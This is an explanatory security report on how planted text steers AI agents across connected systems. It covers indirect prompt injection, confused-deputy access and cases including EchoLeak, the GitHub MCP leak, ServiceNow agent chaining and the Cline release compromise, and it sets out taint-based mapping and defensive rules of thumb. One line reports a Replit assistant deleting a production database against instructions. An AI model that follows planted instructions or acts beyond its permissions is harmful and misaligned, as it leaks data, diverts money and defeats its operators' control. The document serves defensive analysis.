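# Attack Paths Across Systems Through AI Agents: Assessing Their Likelihood and Impact

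## What is an attack path across systems through an AI agent?

An attack path is a chain of steps, each making the next possible, that leads from a point an attacker can reach to an operation that does serious harm. Security engineers have long mapped such chains through computer networks, and AI agents add a new kind of link. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out actions by calling tools, usually with credentials granted by a user or an organisation. A company that lets one agent work in its mailbox, supplier records and payment system has connected those systems, even if no network diagram shows it. Someone who can get a message into the mailbox may be able to move money through the agent without logging in to anything.

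The language model only takes in and produces text, and ordinary software around it carries out its requests. A tool is a function in that software, such as one that looks up an invoice. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software runs it, and the result comes back as more text, which the model uses to write its next request. A connector links such tools to a particular outside system, such as a mailbox or a database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to external tools and data. Because the outside system restricts access, the agent also needs delegated credentials, which are secret keys or access tokens that let it act for a user or under its own identity. The outside system checks these credentials when a request arrives, but it cannot check why the model made the request.

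### Why a text can steer an agent

Before each step, the software combines the developer's instructions, the user's task and whatever the tools have returned into one long text for the model. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, current agents are vulnerable because they generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in an email, file or web page that looks like normal working material.

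In SQL injection, a similar problem in older software, an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind it runs that text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database engine can never run it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that calculation separates instructions from data. Developers can label outside text as data, train models to give the developer's instructions priority, and screen for suspicious content. These measures make planted text less likely to work, but David C doubts they will ever reduce the chance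 to zero, because the underlying model still doesn't distinguish instructions from data. This is a judgement, not a proof, but the tests so far give no reason to reject it. In the public contest behind CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked each of the 13 frontier models at least once.

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads while doing its task. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing into the model's chat window. Greshake and colleagues showed, on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications they built, that a third party could steer a model remotely by leaving text where the model would later retrieve it. They also described how an attacker could deliver the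 text more directly, by emailing an account that a model monitors.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) illustrates the idea with an employer who has a model assess job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains a line telling the model to rate this candidate above all others. The model receives both the employer's trusted request and the untrusted CV as text. If the model only writes an assessment, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent may act on what it reads without that check.

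### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives firewalls and connections to third-party services as examples. Data from the untrusted side should pass a check before the trusted side uses it. MITRE's *Trust Boundary Violation*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that when a program puts trusted and untrusted data into the same structure, programmers lose track of which data has been checked, and the program eventually uses some that has not. An agent's input mixes trusted and untrusted data in this way by design. A program can check that an account number has the right number of digits, but no comparable check exists for instructions in plain language, because they can be worded in endless ways.

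Hostile text is dangerous mainly because the agent can do things that the sender cannot. Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which he calls "nearly true", about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler permission to write to files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its use. The billing file was in the same directory. One user learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

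The user had not broken into anything, and the code that wrote the output had been correct when its author wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the staff who installed it, with no way to specify which authority to use for which file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could not give it one for the billing file unless they had one themselves.

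A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it by someone who lacks it. The term fits an agent well, since the organisation gives the agent its access but anyone who writes to the agent can supply some of the text it reads. Hardy's remedy, in which every write names the authority behind it, fits less well. A programmer can rewrite a compiler to do this because a compiler follows fixed code, but a model that mistakes a planted line for an instruction may name the wrong authority. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and looks for protection outside the model. One rule in David C's post, which comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the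 company would let the stranger do. The rule is sound but restrictive, because a company that buys an agent to act on its email usually wants it to do more than that.

### Crossing systems without breaking in

Intruders in a conventional attack also move from one system to the next, which defenders call lateral movement. Most of the techniques in MITRE's *Lateral Movement* require the intruder to gain entry to each new machine or account, whether by exploiting a software flaw, taking over a logged-in session or presenting a stolen access token. Some intruders use valid credentials, but they hold those credentials themselves. On a path through an agent, the attacker does not need a password, token or session for the second system, because the organisation has deliberately given the agent access and the agent makes the request.

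The most similar technique in MITRE's list is tainting shared content, where an intruder adds malicious code to a shared drive and waits for someone to open the file. That technique requires the victim's machine to run code, whereas an attack through an agent may need only a paragraph of ordinary prose. A defender who watches for exploits, strange logins and stolen tokens could miss an attack through an agent entirely.

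The harm an attack path can cause depends on what the agent can do at the end of it. A consequential operation is an action, such as paying money, changing access rights or releasing private data, whose misuse causes serious or hard-to-reverse harm. CAISI contrasts a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email with one that sends out a large amount of user data. The attacker succeeds in both cases, but the results are very different. David C gauges the potential harm by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

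### The procurement agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a scenario in which the consequential operation is making payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with five partner agencies. All six belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026.

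In the illustrative scenario, a hypothetical organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action takes place under a trusted identity, and this delays detection. The agencies call this a confused deputy. NSA (2026) says over-privileged agents "can amplify the impact of a single compromise".

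Now take an invented manufacturer with a procurement agent of its own. This agent reads supplier email, edits supplier records in a contract repository and approves payments. The attacker compromises no tool, and starts with nothing more than the address to which suppliers write. The path has three steps:

1. A message arrives that looks like routine supplier correspondence and contains planted instructions. The agent reads the message and follows them.
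2. The agent opens the supplier's record in the contract repository and replaces the bank details with the attacker's.
3. An invoice from the supplier falls due. The agent compares it with the contract and the record, finds nothing amiss and approves the payment, which goes to the attacker.

The payment may come weeks after the email. By then the email is no longer in the agent's input, but the false bank details are still in the record, and the agent can approve the payment in a session where it reads nothing hostile. The invoice can be genuine, and because suppliers sometimes change banks, the edit to the record is not unusual on its own.

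Similar products are already in use. Microsoft reports that its Procurement Agent reads incoming supplier emails for Farmlands Cooperative, a large rural supplier in New Zealand, summarises the changes suppliers request and drafts follow-ups on late orders. Microsoft also says the agent automates half of the cooperative's email traffic on purchase orders. According to Microsoft's set-up instructions, an administrator can have the email function track messages from any vendor. At Farmlands, however, staff approve the requested changes, whereas the attack path to the money in the invented example depends on the agent editing the record and approving the payment by itself.

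### How three reviews can miss one path

The risk of an attack path combines its likelihood with its impact. Likelihood is the estimated chance that someone attempts and completes the path within a stated period. Impact is the harm that follows if the path reaches its consequential operation. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that predates such agents, divides likelihood into the chance that an attacker makes an attempt and the chance that the attempt, once made, does harm.

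Suppose that the manufacturer has a different team review each of the three systems. All the ratings below are illustrative.

| System | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | What the team takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | High: anyone can write to the address | Low: a bad message wastes some time | Moderate | Reading a message changes nothing elsewhere |
| Contract repository | Moderate: wrong entries occur now and then | Moderate: staff can restore the old entry | Moderate | Whoever has the right to edit is acting for the company |
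| Payments | Low: money goes only to accounts on record | High: the company may not recover the money | Moderate | The accounts on record are correct |

Each of these ratings is defensible, but each depends on a condition in another system that the team did not examine. Suppose the payments team puts the chance of a payment to a wrong account at 1 in 100 per year, because wrong account numbers seldom get into the records. That may be right for ordinary mistakes across all suppliers, but once an attacker's account number is in a supplier's record, the next payment to that supplier will almost certainly go to the wrong account unless someone checks the new details by other means. The email team has rated the impact as low, although it may equal the full value of an invoice. If the agent is easy to steer and the later steps rarely fail, the path has the impact the payments team found and a likelihood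 closer to the email team's estimate, a combination that no team has recorded.

NIST's general advice already covers this case. Attackers can exploit some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, so analysing several vulnerabilities together is more useful than analysing each alone. The guide recommends using threat scenarios, which are sets of events, ordered in time, that end in harm. A manager cannot make up for the lack of a joint analysis by combining the three finished ratings afterwards. NIST treats the worst single impact as the usual upper limit when an organisation combines separate risks, but cautions that this limit may not hold when several risks materialise together.

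Separate reviews of each system can still find the path. A payments reviewer who asks who can change a supplier's bank details, and on whose instructions, will soon trace the changes to the mailbox. Fraudsters have long sent human clerks false notices of new bank details, and careful companies respond by telephoning the supplier on a known number and by having different people edit records and release payments. An agent that can read the mailbox, edit supplier records and release payments removes that separation. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise developers to restore it by using separate roles for reading and acting, with clear boundaries between them. Separate roles alone do not break the path, because if a second agent approves payments using bank details from the repository without a further check, the false record carries the attack from the first agent to the second.

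## What have documented attack paths looked like?

Researchers have built attack paths similar to the procurement agent's in commercial products. In February 2026, an attacker who had probably used such a path released altered software that thousands of developers downloaded. In these cases, the planted text was in bug reports, emails and support tickets, which organisations invite strangers or junior staff to write.

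### Private data sent out through an agent

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which their owners can make private or public. Anyone may file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one account owned a public repository containing a small game and several private repositories containing personal information. The researchers planted instructions in an issue they filed on the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent was Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus and using GitHub's official MCP connector.

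The agent fetched the issues, followed the planted instructions and read the private repositories. It then opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository, where anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

Every request passed GitHub's access checks because the agent used the owner's credentials, and the owner may read the private repositories and write to the public one. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by patching its server. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have refused the call to a private repository, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs, which promotes its own scanner and policy tool, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have blocked this attack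 before the agent reached any private data, however persuasive the issue was. It would also prevent the agent from comparing two projects in one session when the owner wants it to.

Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called EchoLeak. Copilot answers questions about a user's work by retrieving relevant material, including email, and adding it to the model's input. An email from outside the company could make Copilot send out private data from that input. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, writes that the same kind of attack had already been seen in a dozen products. In the usual version, planted instructions make the system fetch private data and put it in the address of a link, which sends the data to the attacker's server when someone clicks it.

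In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe an attack that needed no click, only a single crafted email from a sender with no account on the system. Microsoft had put several defences on the path, and the attack got past each of them, including the classifier that spots injected prompts and the redaction of links.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its patch in May. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft says that attackers obtained no sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.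 Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their full title because the product was in commercial use, although nobody has identified a victim.

### One agent enlisting another

ServiceNow sells software for running company support desks, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, used this feature to reach data that no single agent on the path was meant to disclose. He deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and update records.

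Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. From that account he filed a ticket with instructions planted in its description. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, the instructions made it look for another agent with the tools it lacked, and the platform's orchestrator supplied the record agent. The record agent copied the contents of a ticket that the low-privileged user could not open into that user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

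The copying worked because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. David C's rule would have stopped the agents from opening the confidential ticket, because it reduces privileges to those of the party whose text the model is processing.

ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the cause was "certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the model. By default, agents that share a channel join the same team and can discover each other. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, advises administrators to put agents with different duties on different teams and to run powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action first. Either measure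 would probably have stopped the demonstration. On separate teams, the agent that read the ticket could not have called the one that edited records. In supervised mode, an administrator who had asked only for a ticket to be categorised would have had reason to reject copying another ticket into it.

### From an issue title to a software release

Cline is an AI coding assistant whose developers distribute its command-line version through npm, a public registry of software packages. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated workflow in which an agent built on Claude sorted new issues in Cline's GitHub repository. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that the workflow inserted each issue's title directly into the model's prompt. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands and edit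 files.

A reviewer who looked at this workflow alone could reasonably have rated the risk as small. Khan points out in *Clinejection* that the workflow's GitHub token had restricted permissions, and that the only secret directly exposed was the key for using the model. The danger came from a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to save time, which the workflow shared with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. An issue title could induce the agent to install an attacker's code, which could then tamper with the cache. When the nightly job later loaded the tampered files, the attacker could take the tokens it held for authorising new releases.

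Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up three times but got no answer, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) by Michael Bargury, another security researcher. Cline's maintainers merged a fix within about half an hour after Khan published his findings on 9 February, but an attacker had already used his technique. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained it. He thinks the attacker found the technique in a public copy of the repository, where Khan had tested it.

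On 17 February, someone used a compromised token to publish an altered version of Cline, according to the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI agent, on the user's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads before the maintainers withdrew the version roughly eight hours later. They also revoked the token and, according to the longer text of the advisory at Miggo, switched to a publishing method that ties releases to GitHub's own workflow.

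The release and its recipients are not in dispute, but it is less certain that the issue led to the theft of the token. Bargury infers this link with high confidence from the timing, the copied technique and traces of the attacker's account. SafeDep notes that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, although Plushcap's summary of Cline's post-mortem traces the vulnerability to the issue-sorting workflow. If Bargury is right, the attacker already had a working token when the vulnerability was fixed on 9 February, and that token was revoked only after the bad release.

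Bargury also believes that the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. The same account had probed a test repository at the software company New Relic the day before, and the altered release contained no malware. But the users who installed it had not agreed to take part in a test, and the attacker could have used the same token to publish a harmful release.

### Running an attacker's code

A flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, shows how a safeguard can become part of an attack path. Cursor's users can keep an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. An attacker could tamper with the environment in which the agent runs its commands, so that a harmless command on the list would run code the attacker chose. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* notes that the allowlist made this easier, because it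 had already approved the commands the attacker needed. The article also cites CVE-2025-59532 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where the agent's own output could redefine the limits of the sandbox, the restricted area in which it was supposed to work.

Researchers at the AI Now Institute reached a similar result when they used Anthropic and OpenAI agents defensively, to assess the security of third-party code. Instructions planted in material the agents read led them to run malicious code on the user's machine.

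The security company Rein Security claims to have found a longer path in the AI shopping assistant of a large retailer that it does not name. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays the five stages:

1. The assistant's product comparison feature fetched content from outside websites, including content that an attacker controlled.
2. The app's search field filtered requests less strictly than its chat window, so instructions typed there escaped the check that limits conversations to shopping.
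3. The assistant disclosed parts of its internal prompt and information about its tools.
4. The researchers used this to run code in the system behind the assistant.
5. They found keys for Google Maps in the mobile app's traffic, which they had decrypted.

Rein says it found the flaws on 12 March 2026 and told the retailer the next day, and that the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July. It says its researchers worked in a phone emulator, modified no production system and saw no user's data but their own. Outsiders cannot check these claims without knowing which retailer it was. Even if the account is accurate, it does not describe a strict five-step path, because the Maps keys were in the app's traffic and none of the first four stages seems necessary to obtain them. The fourth stage is the serious claim, but the published summary does not explain what the researchers could have reached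 from there.

### The same access with stolen tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole data through an AI agent's connections without steering the agent itself. Companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, to their records in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. The attackers obtained the tokens that Drift used for those connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to at least 18 August they used the tokens to export customer accounts, support cases and user details from many companies' Salesforce systems.

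To gain more access, the attackers searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. They also used tokens from Drift's email connector to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

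In the terms used earlier, this path is ordinary lateral movement, because the attackers held the credentials themselves, but they could reach exactly the systems that Drift's connectors could. They planted no text, so even the best prompt injection filter would have made no difference. Similarly, a thief with the credentials of the invented manufacturer's procurement agent could edit supplier records and approve payments without sending an email.

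### The cases compared

| Case | Entry point | Systems crossed | Authority used | Operation reached | Demonstration or real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP (2025) | Issue on a public repository | Public repository, agent, private repositories, public repository | Owner's GitHub credentials | Release of private data | Research demonstration |
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email from outside | Mailbox, Copilot, attacker's server | The user's access through Copilot | Release of company data | Research finding; no known misuse |
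| ServiceNow Now Assist (2025) | Ticket from a low-privileged user | Ticket, reading agent, record agent, another ticket | Administrator's privileges | Release of a confidential record; in other tests, a change of role | Research demonstration |
| Cline (2026) | Title of a GitHub issue | Issue-sorting agent, shared cache, publishing job, npm | The agent's right to run commands, then a publishing token | Release of altered software | Used against real users; link from issue to token inferred |
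| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 (2026) | The environment in which commands run | Coding agent, user's machine | Commands approved in advance | Running an attacker's code | Disclosed flaw |
| Unnamed retailer (2026) | Outside web content and a search field | Shopping assistant, the system behind it | The assistant's own access | Running code, by Rein's account | Vendor's claim, not independently confirmed |
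| Salesloft Drift (2025) | Stolen connector tokens | Drift's connectors, Salesforce, some email accounts | Drift's tokens | Mass export of customer data | Used against real victims; no agent steered |

The number of steps in a path depends partly on who counts them. Snyk, another security company, divides the Cline path into seven steps, while Bargury describes the same events in five. Only the first of Snyk's seven steps involves a language model, and the rest are conventional intrusion. By a similar count, the GitHub path has about four steps, and the agent carries out all but the first: the attacker files the issue, then the agent reads it, reads the private repositories, and posts what it found.

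In the GitHub, EchoLeak and ServiceNow cases, the path crosses a trust boundary twice, first when an outsider's text enters the agent's input and again when private data reaches a place where the outsider can read it. The second crossing is usually easier to guard, because ordinary software can detect that data from a private repository is about to enter a public one, while recognising a planted instruction requires a filter to interpret the meaning of a sentence. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity, a security firm, also favours technical limits that make an action impossible, such as blocking image addresses in Copilot. Zenity's Bargury dismisses trained or instructed restraint as "an imaginary boundary". The firm concedes that technical limits stop only some attacks and remove some functionality, and says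 that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure.

Two rules of thumb are meant to identify dangerous agents before anyone attacks them. Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have any two of these without human approval, but not all three. The GitHub agent had all three, so the rule would have flagged it. ServiceNow's agents also had all three, but the rule would have flagged them only if a reviewer noticed that a ticket inside the company's own system can carry information out to the person who filed it.

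The Cline agent is a harder case for the rule. It read untrusted titles and could run commands, but the only private data it could directly reach was one key. A reviewer might well have counted two properties and let it run unattended. The publishing tokens belonged to a different job, but the two jobs shared a cache that neither job's description would need to mention. The supplier record in the procurement example plays the same role as the cache, because one process writes to it and another relies on its contents.

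Human approval could have interrupted several of these paths if people had not given it in advance. A GitHub owner who selects "Always Allow" has approved the call to the private repositories before the attacker writes the issue. Cursor's allowlist worked the same way, as did the autonomous mode in which ServiceNow's tools must run for Costello's attack to succeed. An organisation that relies on a person to stop a path should therefore check whether that person still sees each request.

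Researchers reported the EchoLeak flaw, and the vendor patched it before any known misuse. Cline's maintainers had nearly four weeks to do the same between Khan's report and when the attacker opened the issue. The attackers in the Cline and Drift cases obtained working tokens and lost access only when those tokens were revoked, after the harm had occurred.

### What the published cases leave out

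The wider record has grown quickly. In 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, issued *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while this one links nearly every category of risk to vulnerability entries, vendor advisories and breach reports, according to Help Net Security. OWASP follows 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15.

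The number of advisories for a project depends on how many people examine it and whether its maintainers publish what they find, so these figures are not a ranking of danger. A product with no advisories may be safe or may not have been examined. Researchers can read the code of open-source projects, but they have to probe most commercial products from outside. OWASP also links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of top risks for agents, which shows how many kinds of failure injection can contribute to but not how often attackers try it.

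Many documented incidents did not involve an attacker steering an agent. In March 2026, an attack bot stole the publishing token for LiteLLM, a package many agent frameworks depend on, and released two versions with a backdoor. Users downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in about three hours. A package called postmark-mcp, which passed as an email connector, went through fifteen clean versions before its author added a line that sent data out. Both attacks compromised software that agents rely on, without needing a model to misread anything. In 2025, a coding assistant at Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, with no attacker involved. OWASP's roundup for early 2026 also includes a breach of Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the attackers in that breach used Claude and ChatGPT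 as their own tools. Adding up all these incidents to estimate the risk to a procurement agent would combine several different kinds of events.

The cases that do fit are a selective sample. Security companies found most of those in the table, and they tend to choose well-known products whose flaws will attract notice. They seldom publish attacks that fail. OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* carries one firm's announcement that it is proud to have two of its discoveries cited in OWASP's list. OWASP describes its quarterly roundups as selections. The one for the second quarter of 2026 has six cases, and OWASP cautions that the one for the first quarter is not meant to be exhaustive.

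A successful demonstration also tends to appear in several publications, so multiple reports can describe one experiment. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reproduces Invariant Labs' post as a report, although the only private data exposed was in repositories that the researchers had set up for the purpose. Cisco's 2026 report describes the same experiment, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*.

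Published attack paths don't show how common such paths are, because the number of systems researchers examined is missing. Suppose researchers publish seven working paths, each in a different product. That would be 70 per cent of the products tested if they tested ten, but only 1 per cent if they tested 700. Controlled tests can fill part of this gap because they record failures as well as successes, but they provide little evidence of how often real attackers try.

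Attacks on real organisations, by contrast, may be missing because nobody recognised them or because the victim kept quiet. None of the seven paths in the table ends in a diverted payment, but that is only weak evidence that such payments don't happen. If the invented manufacturer paid an attacker through a false supplier record, its accountants might well attribute the loss to ordinary invoice fraud and never look at the email that started the attack.

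## How can the paths open to an agent be mapped before an attack?

Researchers and attackers found the paths in the published cases by probing products already in use. An organisation can look for the paths through its own agent before the agent is in use, because it set up most of the connections itself. It can list the mailboxes the agent reads, the records the agent can change and the credentials the agent holds. It can't predict which sentence will get the model to follow an attacker's instructions, so it is safer to assume that any text from an outsider may steer whatever the agent does after reading it.

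An agent's attack paths can be mapped with taint tracing, a method from the analysis of ordinary programs. Data from an untrusted source is marked as tainted, and the mark passes to whatever that data influences. In an ordinary program, an analyst can follow the taint from one variable to the next, and values the untrusted data never touches stay clean. Taint can't be traced this precisely through a language model, because any part of its input can affect any part of its output. One hostile email therefore taints everything the agent writes for the rest of the session.

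*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's (CSA) general guidelines on securing AI systems, advises organisations to start by mapping the agent's workflow to find the points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. One of its use cases is automated client onboarding, where the agent has to read documents from people the company does not yet know. The taint would therefore begin with the applicant's documents, and the operation to protect would be the opening of an account. Another use case, automated fraud detection, is more difficult because some of the text the agent reads may come from the people it is checking.

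### Listing what the agent can reach

Mapping starts with an inventory of the agent's inputs, tools, identities, permissions and memory. Inputs and tools are usually listed in the configuration. Identities and permissions take more work, because one account may have rights in several systems, and nobody may have reviewed those rights together. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. At the invented manufacturer, the procurement agent's account can edit any supplier record, but the company granted that right so the agent could make changes that purchasing staff want. The inventory should therefore record on whose behalf the agent uses each permission.

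Memory is easy to underestimate because it includes every store that the agent writes to and something else later reads. If the procurement agent keeps notes between sessions, such as the right contact at each supplier, those notes are memory in the usual sense. The supplier record also counts as memory, as does the cache in the Cline case.

Next, the reviewer marks the inputs that outsiders can write to. An outsider is anyone who lacks the authority to carry out the operation at the end of the path. A junior employee who can file a ticket but cannot read confidential ones is an outsider for the purpose of releasing a confidential ticket, as in the case of ServiceNow's agents. The reviewer also marks the consequential operations and, ideally, the details of each that matter. For a payment, these include which invoice the agent approves and which account receives the money.

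For the procurement agent, the illustrative inventory looks like this:

| Item | What the agent can do | Can outsiders write to it directly? | Consequential operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Read | Yes, anyone with the address | None |
| Invoices | Read | Yes, any supplier | None |
| Agent's notes | Read and write | No | None |
| Supplier record | Read and write | No | Changing bank details |
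| Payment system | Approve an invoice | No | Paying money |

### Following the taint

The remaining work is a reachability search. Draw an arrow from one item to another whenever the first can influence the second. Let X₀ be the set of items that outsiders can write to. Each round adds everything that a tainted item points to:

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ { v : some u in Xₖ has an arrow to v }

The search stops when a round adds nothing. If the final set contains a consequential operation, at least one path leads to it, and following the arrows backwards recovers the steps. On the procurement agent the search takes four rounds:

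| Round | Newly tainted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mailbox, invoices | Outsiders write to them |
| 1 | The current session | The agent reads both |
| 2 | Notes, supplier record, choice of invoice to approve | The session can write to the first two and make the third |
| 3 | Later sessions, account that receives the money | Later sessions read the notes and the record, and the payment system takes the account from the record |
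| 4 | Nothing | Everything that later sessions can change is already tainted |

The path that three separate reviews missed ends at the receiving account, which is tainted in round 3. Round 2 also reveals an unexpected second path. A planted instruction could make the agent approve an invoice that the company disputes, and the money would go to a real supplier's correct account. This is probably a smaller risk because only a dishonest supplier would gain from it, but a check on bank details would not stop it.

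The reviewer can also use the map to test a control by deleting an arrow and running the search again. Suppose the company forbids any session that has read email from changing bank details. This rule fails because the notes can carry the instruction into a later session that has read no email. Suppose instead that the company blocks changes to bank details from any session until a clerk has telephoned the supplier on a known number. If the clerk's check is sound, the receiving account no longer appears in the tainted set, although the choice of invoice still does.

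Because taint only spreads, the search needs to follow each arrow just once, which matters when an agent has many tools. In its post on toxic flows, Invariant Labs (2025) argues that reviewers have to consider every possible combination of an agent's tools, and 20 tools allow more than a million combinations. A simple taint search avoids listing them all by ignoring steps that need two separate conditions at once. The logic-based attack graphs in the next section can express such steps.

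The same simplification makes the search overestimate what outside text can influence. If an agent works from email, the search will mark almost everything it touches as tainted, and the map won't help anyone decide what to fix first. Marking individual details, such as the account number rather than the whole payment, keeps the map useful. Even then, the search shows only that outside text could influence the operation, not whether the model would follow instructions in that text.

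### Rules that count capabilities

Few teams will draw a graph for every agent they install. The two rules of thumb from the published cases replace the graph with a short list of questions, and what each rule catches depends on its exact wording.

Willison's trifecta combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless". A tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link to click can carry data to an attacker. Vendors fixed almost all of the earlier cases on Willison's list, usually by blocking the way out. But when users connect tools from different sources through MCP, no single vendor is responsible for the combination, and Willison advises those users to avoid the trifecta altogether. He has little faith in products that claim to filter out 95 per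 cent of attacks, because that rate would be too low in web security.

The trifecta is in effect a taint search that always starts at untrusted content, passes through private data and ends at a channel to the outside. The procurement agent can read hostile email and private supplier data but has no tool for sending messages. A reviewer who applies the trifecta would find only two of the three capabilities and let the agent run, even though it could still pay the attacker. This theft doesn't depend on any data leaving the company, although the payment's reference line could arguably count as a channel to the outside.

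Willison acknowledged this gap when he welcomed Meta's alternative. The trifecta covers only data theft, he wrote in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), and other attacks on agents with tools can be nastier. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
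- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the model, such as a record or an account balance. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The procurement agent has all three, so the rule would have stopped it from running without supervision. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information, so a person has to confirm any action, such as a reservation or a deposit.

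Because the limit applies only "within one session," an attack can still pass between sessions. If the manufacturer splits the work, one session might read email and update supplier records, and a fresh session might later read those records and approve payments. A reviewer who considers the contract repository an ordinary internal system would assign [A] and [C] to the first session and [B] and [C] to the second, which appears to read only trusted data. Both sessions would pass, even though the supplier record carries the false bank details from the first to the second.

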